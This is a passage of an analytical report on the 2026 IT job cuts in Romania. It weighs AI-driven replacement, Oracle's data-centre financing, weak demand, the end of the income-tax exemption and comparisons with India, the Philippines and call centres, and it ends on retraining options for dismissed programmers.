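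Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast argued in October that an employer's plan has to name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). This is a sensible minimum, but none of the employers with known cuts in Romania appears to have publicly named that work.

### Oracle's filing and its spending on AI

Oracle linked job cuts to AI most directly. In its annual report to the US markets regulator, *Form 10-K* (2026), it wrote that adopting AI across its operations had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". AI probably did remove some jobs at Oracle, because the company was describing cuts that had already happened and can face legal action over false statements in the report.

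But Oracle gave no number, country or type of work. The sentence is in the chapter on risks to investors, where lawyers have good reason to include any potential problem, and it is separate from the reasons for the restructuring plan. Cyprus Mail's *Oracle cuts 21000 jobs in fiscal 2026 amid AI driven transition* (2026) combined the two by describing the restructuring as partly driven by AI adoption.

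The Stack reported that Oracle's co-chief executive, Mike Sicilia, had told analysts that the company had a thousand AI agents in operation. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Depending on the tasks, they could be doing the work of thousands of people or of almost no one.

The financing claim has better evidence. Oracle's capital spending rose from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, mainly because it expanded its data centres. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion, which left a gap of $23.7 billion. The company raised $42.7 billion by selling bonds and $5.0 billion by selling preferred stock.

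Weak demand is a poor explanation for Oracle's 21,000 job cuts, although particular products may have been doing badly. The company's profit rose from $12.4 billion to $17.1 billion, and the value of its contracted but undelivered work rose from $138 billion to $638 billion.

The job cuts could pay for only a small part of the data centres. If each of the 21,000 people cost Oracle $100,000 a year, the company would save $2.1 billion a year, less than 4% of its capital spending. Severance and other restructuring costs came to $1.84 billion in the same year, so the cuts can have saved little cash at first. But the annual saving would cover most of the interest on the bonds Oracle issued that year, which is about $2.4 billion a year at the rates in the annual report.

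The 526 jobs Oracle cut in Romania in June would save it about EUR 19 million a year at the industry's average salary, less than it spends on capital investment in four hours. That is too little to explain closing a Bucharest team to fund a data centre. If Oracle is cutting jobs to finance data centres, that could explain its worldwide savings target, but Romania's share of the target came from decisions about teams and products that Oracle hasn't explained. According to The Stack, it is contested whether automation or the need for cash is driving cuts like these.

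Some software companies link their job cuts to AI more openly. Mareș reported that the Australian company Atlassian cut about 1,600 jobs partly to pay for new AI investment.

### The Romanian cases

| Firm | Best-supported AI claim | Evidence for it | Main rival cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Financing | Record data-centre spending and borrowing; the stated reason for the first round was a shift of resources to cloud services and AI | Overlapping teams |
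| Endava | Lower orders (weak) | Revenue fell outside the work that Endava calls AI-driven | Weak demand, accounting problems |
| Playtika | Replacement (weak) | The company planned to rely more on AI and automation | Fewer game projects |
| eMAG | None | | Weaker consumer spending, closed showrooms |
| Aumovio | None | | Global cost-cutting, the car industry's troubles |

A Romanian version of the Challenger count would depend heavily on which documents the compiler used. Oracle and eMAG announced 826 job cuts in Romania in 2026. A compiler who used the reasons they gave there would attribute none of the cuts to AI, while one who used Oracle's annual report might attribute 526 of them (64%) to AI.

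Endava is the best place to look for lower orders because it depends on client contracts. A client who expects AI to shorten the work may order fewer hours in advance. But Endava's management mentioned only uneven demand, slower contracts and closer examination of technology spending, which also occur when clients are short of money. Contract renewals would help distinguish the two explanations. If a bank ordered 20% fewer programming hours but kept its technology budget unchanged, the likely reason would be AI or an in-house team, whereas a cut to the whole budget would suggest weak demand. Endava has not published this kind of information.

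The claim that employers use AI as a pretext for job cuts fits Romania less well than the United States, because employers in Romania seldom mentioned AI when they announced cuts. The link to AI has come largely from press coverage and commentators. Outsourcing firms have a good reason not to mention AI, because saying publicly that it can do their programmers' work invites clients to ask for lower prices.

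### What AI does to programmers' output

Replacement is at least plausible, because AI now has a large effect on how much code programmers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the head of technology told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

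AI explains only part of the increase. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Its main estimate is a gain of 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as use accumulated. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

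The extra code left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests. Humans reviewed 68% of all pull requests, down from 89%, as AI reviewers took on more of the work. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

He and his colleagues regard their result as an upper bound, since the company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on spending. The gain could be smaller in Romania, where many teams probably maintain clients' older systems. AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The tools are also expensive relative to Romanian salaries. Spending on one of them, Claude Code, reached $856 per developer a month, roughly a quarter of the country's average gross IT salary. An American employer pays the same but saves far more on each programmer it no longer needs.

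AI tools also increase the amount of code more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common. Using the full set of AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects each developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

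The researchers explain the difference by bottlenecks: people still have to test, review and release what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model that gives the two equal weight, output *Y* depends on code *C* and human effort *H*:

*Y* = (0.5 × *C*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

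If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1, and tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited code raises it by no more than 26%. That limit would rise if AI also took over reviewing, as it had already begun to do at the company that He and colleagues studied.

More new apps also appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, reports that downloads did not grow either. These findings matter less for Romania because the study leaves out software that companies commission for their own use, which is much of what Romanian programmers write.

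Neither study measured employment. The number of programmers an employer needs depends on how much software it wants and how fast each person works. If output per person rises by 46% and the amount of work stays the same, the employer needs 32% fewer people. With Demirer and colleagues' 30% gain in releases, it needs 23% fewer. If the amount of work grows as fast as output per person, it needs as many people as before.

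At the company in He and colleagues' study, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number per developer roughly doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of them, though, were managers who had gone back to programming. Eastwood's article advises employers to have smaller teams, but not necessarily fewer developers, since one of its options is to keep them all and have more teams working on more projects.

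### Hiring of junior programmers

The best evidence on jobs points to less hiring rather than more dismissals. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied what happened when 5,414 multinational companies adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant launched for businesses in January 2023. The companies already used GitHub to manage their code.

Early adopters of Copilot were already hiring more, so simply comparing them with non-adopters would mislead. The researchers instead used each company's scheduled GitHub contract review date, set before Copilot existed. A review made it easier to buy Copilot but had no other obvious connection with hiring. A year later, companies that had reached their review date were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting, and they hired fewer technical staff. Because the review changed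 the decision of only about one company in five, the effect on those companies must have been much larger than the average difference in hiring between the two groups.

Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, at the companies that adopted Copilot because of the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers didn't change. Dismissals and resignations did not rise, and the companies' total technical workforce stayed about the same over the first year. Hiring of accountants did not fall either, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

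This is the strongest study available on the question, though one of its authors works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Its data end in June 2025, before rival tools such as Claude Code had versions for large companies. Newer tools do more of the work by themselves, so their effect on employment could be larger and include dismissals.

Romanian IT companies hired 12,478 people in 2025. If AI reduced all hiring by 29% from that level, they would take on about 3,600 fewer people a year, which is more than the 2,500 cuts in the October figure. The real effect is probably smaller because not every hire is a programmer, many Romanian firms are far smaller than those in the study, and some had already adopted AI by 2025.

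AI only partly explains weaker hiring. At companies that did not adopt Copilot during the study period, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to the wider downturn.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews other studies, which disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior employment. One objection to blaming AI is that the number of juniors falls in any hiring slump. Suppose a company has 100 juniors, promotes 25 of them each year and hires 25 replacements. If it stops hiring, it has 75 juniors a year later and more seniors than before, even if it has never used AI.

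Two interview studies discuss how AI affects junior workers, but neither can measure how many jobs it has removed. Participants in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said it had become harder to get a first job and partly blamed AI, but the paper cautions that entry-level hiring fell more broadly at the same time. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), based on interviews with 14 software engineers, raises the longer-term concern that if AI does the simple tasks, juniors lose the practice that used to turn them into experienced engineers.

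### The end of the income-tax exemption

Romania had exempted many software developers from income tax on their salaries since the early 2000s. In November 2023 the government limited the exemption to the first 10,000 lei of monthly gross pay, and in January 2025 it ended the exemption. The tax is 10% of what remains after pension and health contributions, which take 35% of gross pay. Ignoring personal deductions and pension options, an exempt developer on the industry's average salary of 15,000 lei went from paying no income tax to paying 325 lei a month after the first change and 975 lei a month after the second.

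| Period | Income tax a month (lei) | Take-home pay (lei) |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2023 | 0 | 9,750 |
| November 2023 to December 2024 | 325 | 9,425 |
| From January 2025 | 975 | 8,775 |

The developer therefore lost 650 lei a month from January 2025, or 6.9% of take-home pay. To make up the loss, an employer would have had to raise the gross salary to 16,111 lei. Including the employer's own contribution, the raise would cost about 1,136 lei (EUR 225) a month. If an outsourcing firm makes a profit of EUR 1,600 a month on a programmer, as in the earlier example, the raise would cut that profit by 14%, to EUR 1,375.

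ANIS's scenarios are in the same range. Outsourcing Today reported that the association expected the change to reduce companies' profitability by 8.8% to 17.6%. ANIS campaigns for lower taxes on the industry, but the sample salary suggests that its estimate was reasonable for firms that compensated their staff for the change. Firms that left gross salaries unchanged would have passed the whole cost to their employees.

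A cost increase of this size could persuade a multinational to put its next team elsewhere, but it is a weaker explanation for the 2026 cuts. IT employment rose slightly in 2025, the first year without the exemption, so the change did not cause an immediate fall. The increase also can't explain why Oracle cut a similar share of its staff worldwide. At most, it may have made Romanian teams slightly more likely to be cut.

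### Demand, over-hiring and cheaper countries

Weak demand explains more of the cuts at outsourcing firms. Endava's revenue was falling, and smaller client budgets were among the main complaints in the ANIS survey. Demand within Romania was also weak. The economy shrank by 1.9% in the last quarter of 2025 and ended the year in recession, according to Business Forum's *How is AI shaping the future of work in Romania* (2026). Tax rises and high inflation left households with less to spend. Weak domestic demand fits eMAG's explanation for its cuts but matters less for captive centres and exporters.

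The car industry's troubles are a separate source of weak demand. They probably account for much of the job loss at Aumovio, which depends on carmakers' orders. AI may help its engineers write brake software faster, but Aumovio didn't give AI as a reason for the cuts.

Many software companies around the world hired too many people during the pandemic, when interest rates were close to zero and customers wanted to move their business online. The Stack cites the end of both conditions as background to Oracle's layoffs. Over-hiring is a more convincing explanation for the cuts of 2023 than for those of 2026, since companies that over-hired in 2021 have had years to correct the mistake. The exceptions are firms such as Endava that kept their headcount high for longer.

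There is little evidence that the jobs moved to cheaper countries. Oracle wrote in its annual report that it hires in countries where skilled people cost less, and that competition for staff there has raised its expenses. Romania has long been one of those countries, though rising salaries make it less attractive. But Oracle also cut jobs in India, the most obvious alternative. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that companies moved hiring to India after adopting Copilot. If anything, hiring there slowed slightly more than at home. A few Romanian teams may still have lost their work to a cheaper office without any public record of it.

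### The reductions of 2023

The timing of job cuts helps test all these causes. Eight of Romania's ten largest IT companies reduced their workforce in 2023, according to Romania Insider, and the ten together lost about 2,000 employees. Ericsson's Romanian company lost 584, Amazon's development centre 464 and Oracle Global Services 437. That last figure is higher than the 404 jobs Oracle cut across its Romanian companies in late 2025.

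AI could hardly have replaced those workers, because Copilot only became available to businesses in January 2023 and companies adopted it gradually over the next two and a half years. The tax change also came too late to explain the cuts, since the exemption was still in full force until November. Romania Insider attributed the cuts to weak demand from clients with financial problems. Even after the cuts, the ten companies employed about 600 more people than in 2021, because they had hired so many the year before.

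The job losses of 2023 show that Romanian IT employers can cut thousands of jobs without AI, but they don't rule out AI as a cause in 2026, when the tools were far more capable. The early version of Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code. By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied.

The next recovery will be a better test of whether weak demand or AI was the main cause of the slump. Valentin Tătaru, ING's chief economist for Romania, expects the economy to reach its low point in 2026 and improve by 2027, though with fewer new jobs than in past recoveries. If foreign clients also start spending more and IT companies hire juniors again, the main cause was probably weak demand. If orders recover but junior hiring doesn't, AI will be the more likely cause.

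## What the cuts mean for a workforce that sells services abroad

Most Romanian IT jobs exist because foreign companies send work to countries where it costs less. India and the Philippines rely on this outsourcing on a much larger scale, and their industries were still adding jobs in 2025 and 2026. Revenue grew faster than employment in both countries, and India's largest firms added staff by hiring graduates while experienced employees left.

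### India

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, estimated in February 2026 that the industry's revenue would reach $315 billion in the financial year to March, 6.1% more than the year before (*India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling*, 2026). Headcount grew by 2.3%, so revenue per employee rose by about 3.7%. Growth in Romania was much slower in 2025, but turnover also rose faster than employment there.

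The Indian total covers much more than programming. IT services bring in $149 billion, engineering and research for other companies $63 billion, and business process work, such as accounting and customer support, $59 billion. Exports make up 78% of Indian revenue, compared with half to two-thirds for Romanian IT companies.

India's five largest IT services firms added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025 (Business Standard, *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*, 2026). The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. TCS is growing again and has 598,056 employees (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026), about three times the workforce of all Romanian IT companies. Infosys added 4,480 people between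 July and September but had only 551 more employees than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%*, 2026).

Graduate hiring hides a loss of experienced staff. TCS hired about 10,000 graduates, Infosys 8,000 and Wipro 1,000. HCLTech hired 6,136 in the July to September quarter alone, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter, Headcount Hits Record 2.3 Lakh* (2026). Together, the four firms hired about 25,000 graduates but grew by 16,055 employees, so departures must have exceeded experienced hires by at least 9,000.

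Neeti Sharma, who runs the Indian staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that firms were laying off more staff with five to 12 years' experience than they were replacing. The jobs were in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, where AI reduces routine work. In Romania, beginners have the most trouble finding work. An Indian firm that runs a whole project with hundreds of people can probably take on graduates more easily than a Romanian firm that supplies a few developers by the hour.

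A company can add employees without having more orders. TCS's finance chief said the company had invested in a larger bench, the pool of staff not assigned to a project, so some of the new staff may not have a project yet. This can turn out badly if the orders don't come, as it did with Endava's bench.

India is a good comparison for Romania's outsourcing firms, because Indian firms sell similar work to similar clients. It is a weaker comparison for captive centres, which multinationals run for themselves. Nasscom lists these centres among the main sources of growth in India's IT industry, whereas Oracle cut jobs in both India and Romania. India also competes with Romania, though there is little evidence that its growth came from work moved out of Eastern Europe.

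### Call centres

Call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show headcount lower than a year earlier.

The decline in call centre employment began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 it has stalled or fallen while other office jobs have continued to increase. This makes a general slump in office work an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

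In the Philippines, however, employment in contact centres and business process work grew by about 60,000 in 2025, to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The count comes from an industry association (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026). It is compatible with the worldwide fall, because rich countries may have lost more jobs than the Philippines gained. The count also includes back-office work and stops at the end of 2025, while the steepest worldwide drop came in the most recent quarter.

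*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the wider Philippine outsourcing industry employed 1.9 million people in 2025, and that in July 2026 its association cut its employment forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The lower figure would mean a loss of 50,000 jobs from the 2025 level. The upper figure would require growth of about 4% a year, close to the recent rate. The Straits Times treats the revision partly as the correction of an over-ambitious target.

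Philippine employers can also suspend staff for up to six months without dismissing them, a practice known as "floating status". Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call centre employees. Former employees blamed the loss of a contract with the phone company Verizon. If the associations count suspended workers as employed, their totals will not reflect the loss of clients until months later.

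South Africa's outsourcing industry also created 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, the most since 2018, according to the industry body cited in *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

| Industry | Period | Revenue | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian technology industry | Year to March 2026 (estimate) | +6.1% | +2.3% |
| Philippine outsourcing | 2026 (forecast) | +5.3% | +3.6% |
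| Romanian IT companies | 2025 | +1.5% (nine months) | +0.7% (estimate) |
| Call centres worldwide | December 2023 to 2026 | | −5.3% |

Call centres are a poor guide to what will happen to Romanian programmers, because a company may well order more software if the price falls, while people don't phone their bank more often when calls become cheaper to answer. The comparison applies more directly to Romania's own call centres, which had nearly 25,000 employees in 2023.

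### Romania's business-services industry

Many foreign companies also use Romania for accounting, personnel administration, purchasing and customer support. This business-services industry had 280,000 employees in November 2026, according to *Industria serviciilor de afaceri din România generează peste 10% din economia locală* (Dinulescu, 2026). This figure cannot be added to the 195,929 people who worked for IT companies in 2024, because many people are in both counts.

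The best evidence on the overlap is a 2019 count by the industry's association, ABSL. Just over 76,000 of the industry's 178,000 employees, or 43%, worked for companies registered under programming or IT consultancy, according to Business Review. If the share is still the same, about 120,000 of the 280,000 also belong to the IT industry and 160,000 do not. The two industries together would then employ about 356,000 people, not 476,000. An overlap of that size is plausible, since custom software companies alone had about 115,000 employees in 2023.

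Whether an employer counts as an IT company depends on the main activity it registered. In 2019 Accenture and HP were classified under management consultancy, so their Romanian programmers would have counted as business-services staff but not as employees of IT companies. ANIS's figure of 250,000 specialists probably overlaps even more with the business-services count, because it seems to include call-centre staff.

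ABSL's total is no help in judging how employment changed in 2026. Agerpres' *Human capital, innovation and digital transformation* (2025) already gave a total of more than 280,000 a year earlier, and Business Forum's *The ABSL 2024 Report* (2024) gave "over 200,000" in November 2024. That increase is much larger than the 5% average growth ABSL reported for 2025, so the association has probably changed what it counts or rounds very loosely.

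The claim that the industry generates 10% of the economy is also doubtful. A Deloitte study for ABSL put the industry's value added at EUR 35.5 billion, or about EUR 127,000 per employee. IT companies' value added per employee was about EUR 54,000 in 2023, and business-services staff earn less on average than IT staff. The EUR 35.5 billion probably covers more activities than the employee count does.

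The business services industry is unlikely to hire large numbers of dismissed IT workers. In ABSL's 2025 survey of 70 companies, 69% provided IT services, but the association said recruitment had become more cautious and expected this to continue in 2026. Average gross pay was 13,060 lei a month, about 13% below the IT industry's average in 2024.

Labour in Romania still costs less than in most neighbouring countries. Deloitte compared the total cost of employing a mid-level accountant across the region and found only Bulgaria cheaper. It expects India, the Philippines and Bulgaria to be the cheapest of 13 countries in 2030, and Romania to be sixth-cheapest. However, accountants' pay is a weak guide to programmers' pay. Pay also varies widely within Romania, and business-services salaries in Bucharest are 38% above the industry's national average, according to Stiripesurse.ro's *Elimination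 of tax breaks, one of factors that may affect Romania's attractiveness*.

Poland costs more but has a larger pool of experienced staff. Kraków alone had nearly 108,000 people working in 312 service centres in early 2025, according to Poland's ABSL (2025). That is more than a third of the number Romania's ABSL claims for the whole country, though the two associations may count differently. At the Romanian association's awards event in June 2026, Romanian companies acknowledged that low cost no longer set them apart (Income Magazine, *ABSL Awards Gala 2026*, 2026).

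### Will AI bring the work home?

One forecast is that AI will remove the reason to send work to cheaper countries. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this will happen to call centres because the number of calls is limited and an AI agent will cost pennies per call, compared with $2 to $10 for a human. At that price, a company would save very little by choosing a country with low wages.

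A company can also bring programming home while it still needs programmers. Suppose a German company pays EUR 8,000 a month for a programmer at home and EUR 4,000 for one in Cluj. With ten programmers, the Cluj office saves EUR 40,000 a month in staff costs. If managing a foreign office costs EUR 15,000 a month whatever its size, the net saving is EUR 25,000. If AI then halves the number of programmers the company needs, the saving on staff falls to EUR 20,000 and the net saving to EUR 5,000. The company might decide that having the team in its own building is worth EUR 5,000 a month, even though Romanian programmers still cost half as much.

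The strongest evidence for this forecast is the fall in call centre employment that Revelio Labs measured. The evidence for software is much weaker, since Raymond and Dillon found only a slight extra slowdown in Indian hiring. Even call centres have changed more slowly than one would expect from the prices. According to the LessWrong essay, the technology was not yet good enough, some companies rehired people they had dismissed, and customers strongly preferred to talk to a human. The first two obstacles will shrink as AI improves.

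The opposite forecast is that cheaper software will increase demand for people who can build and check it. Suppose AI raises output per programmer by a fraction *g*, and clients receive the whole saving as a lower price. The effect on jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *ε*, which is roughly the percentage by which orders rise when the price falls by 1%:

*new employment ÷ old employment* = (1 + *g*)^(*ε* − 1)

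The table uses the 46% gain in output that He and colleagues estimated.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| 0 (orders stay the same) | −32% |
| 0.5 | −17% |
| 1 | None |
| 1.5 | +21% |

Call centres are probably near the top of this table. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity for the kind of software Romanian firms write, so the formula shows what the disagreement is about but can't settle it. The formula also wrongly treats all programmers as interchangeable.

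India provides the best evidence for the second forecast, because its industry increased revenue and employment while AI coding tools were spreading. Nasscom's review includes a survey of technology buyers in which 56% of executives expected business demand to grow in 2026. But 90% were giving AI a larger share of their digital budgets, and some of that money will go to companies that sell AI tools instead of to programmers.

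AI can also make it easier to send work abroad. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that automatic translation of eBay listings increased international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that something similar may now be happening with labour, because language is less of a barrier. This helps the Philippines more than Romania, which ABSL promotes as having the region's highest share of French, Spanish and Italian speakers. That advantage loses value if an agent in Manila can serve a customer in Lyon through a translation tool.

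Fitch Solutions' *Romania Information Technology Report* forecast in 2025 that AI could speed up digital projects by making them cheaper, but also that it threatened some Romanian outsourcing business models. Both forecasts can come true, for different kinds of work. Testing and routine maintenance are the most exposed, because clients rarely buy more of them when the price falls. Work on new systems is safer, especially where the client needs someone who understands its business and will take responsibility for mistakes.

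American lawmakers and regulators have proposed restrictions on foreign call centres, and The Straits Times warns that clients may postpone expansion abroad before any rule takes effect. Similar rules for software would affect Romania, which sends about 8% of its services exports to the United States.

### From services to Romanian products

ANIS wants the industry to earn more from its own products. In July 2026 it published a study by Implement Consulting Group, summarised in Agerpres' *Productivitatea muncii în sectorul IT&C, cu 16% peste media națională* (2026). According to the study, Romania may fail to move from growth based on low costs to growth based on innovation and its own products.

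Romania starts from a weak position. It spends about 0.3% of GDP on research and development, among the lowest shares in the EU, according to Outsourcing Today's *Technology and innovation, under debate at ANIS International Summit 2026* (2026). That is roughly EUR 1 billion a year. Romanian companies also work together less than companies anywhere else in Central and Eastern Europe. Romania came last in the EU's innovation ranking for 2025, but the ranking covers the whole economy, so it is only indirect evidence about software companies.

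The industry may also have little money left for research after paying its staff. Productivity in IT and communications is only 16% above the national average, according to the ANIS study, while programmers take home more than twice the average wage. An outsourcing firm can cover those wages because the client pays for each month's work, but a product maker has to pay salaries for a year or two before it knows whether anyone will buy the product.

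Product companies need more revenue than custom software companies to employ the same number of people. In 2023, custom software companies earned about EUR 77,000 in revenue per employee, and software publishers about EUR 113,000. At the publishers' average, replacing all 115,000 custom software jobs would take EUR 13 billion of product revenue, nearly eight times what Romanian publishers earned that year.

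Even a few successful products would be worth having, because the savings from AI would stay with their Romanian owners. But moving a whole industry from services to products is very hard, and cheaper programming also helps competitors everywhere. In India, which has a far larger home market, software products bring in only 7% of the technology industry's revenue.

Romanian companies could be a more immediate source of work. Only 5.2% of them used any AI technology in 2025, the lowest share in the EU, where the average was 20%. The ANIS study estimates that wide use of generative AI could add EUR 14 to 16 billion a year to GDP within ten years. Such long-range estimates are speculative, and ANIS's members would benefit from the spending. Still, Romanian programmers already know how to connect AI tools to a factory's old ordering system, and this work doesn't require a new product. But domestic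 clients were also short of money in 2026.

### What dismissed workers can do

Dismissed programmers probably have the best prospects in specialised technical work and at employers outside the IT industry. Romanian banks and insurers advertised far more jobs in early 2026 than a year earlier, although not all were IT jobs. In India, hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year while overall IT hiring fell by 3%, Sharma told Business Standard. Sharma also warned that people who lose traditional jobs may not have the skills for these roles.

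Someone who has tested banking software for eight years has a better chance of moving into checking AI-written code for a bank than of becoming an AI researcher. Learning how payments fail takes years, while an employer can teach a new tool in weeks. A short general course in AI is therefore likely to help less than a project that uses the new tools in a field the person already knows.

Private companies have begun selling retraining to people who lost IT jobs in Romania. JobSquad Tech, a startup launched in September 2025, offers programmes of eight to 12 weeks with practical projects, mentoring and support in the first months of a new job, according to Outsourcing Today's *Professional retraining in the AI era* (2025), a promotional article. The article describes earlier pilot programmes as validated but doesn't report how many graduates found work or what they earned.

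The article cites an EU shortage of 9.7 million IT specialists to support the case for retraining. That figure is how far the EU is from a political target of 20 million specialists by 2030, not a count of vacancies. Romania had 27,300 vacancies across all industries in the third quarter of 2026, 800 more than in the previous quarter, according to official data carried by Agerpres.

There appear to be no published results for retraining dismissed Romanian IT workers. The nearest measured outcomes, from Revelio Labs, are for call centre employees in middle-income countries. Of those who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients use a product) or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Programmers start with more technical skills and should do better,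 but these results suggest that growing occupations may not take in people from shrinking ones.

The Straits Times argues that training schemes should be judged by how many people find work, how long they stay in their jobs and what they earn. A fair test also needs a comparison group. If 60 of 100 people find a job after a course, and 50 of 100 similar people find one without it, the course has helped about ten people. Before paying, a dismissed worker can at least ask how many people who took the course last time found work, in which jobs, and how long it took.

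Severance determines how much time people have to retrain. An Oracle employee with eight years' service who receives eight monthly salaries can take a 12-week course and have about five months' pay left for the job search. Endava's standard offer of two monthly salaries would run out before the course ended, so it makes more sense for someone who receives it to start applying for jobs immediately while studying.
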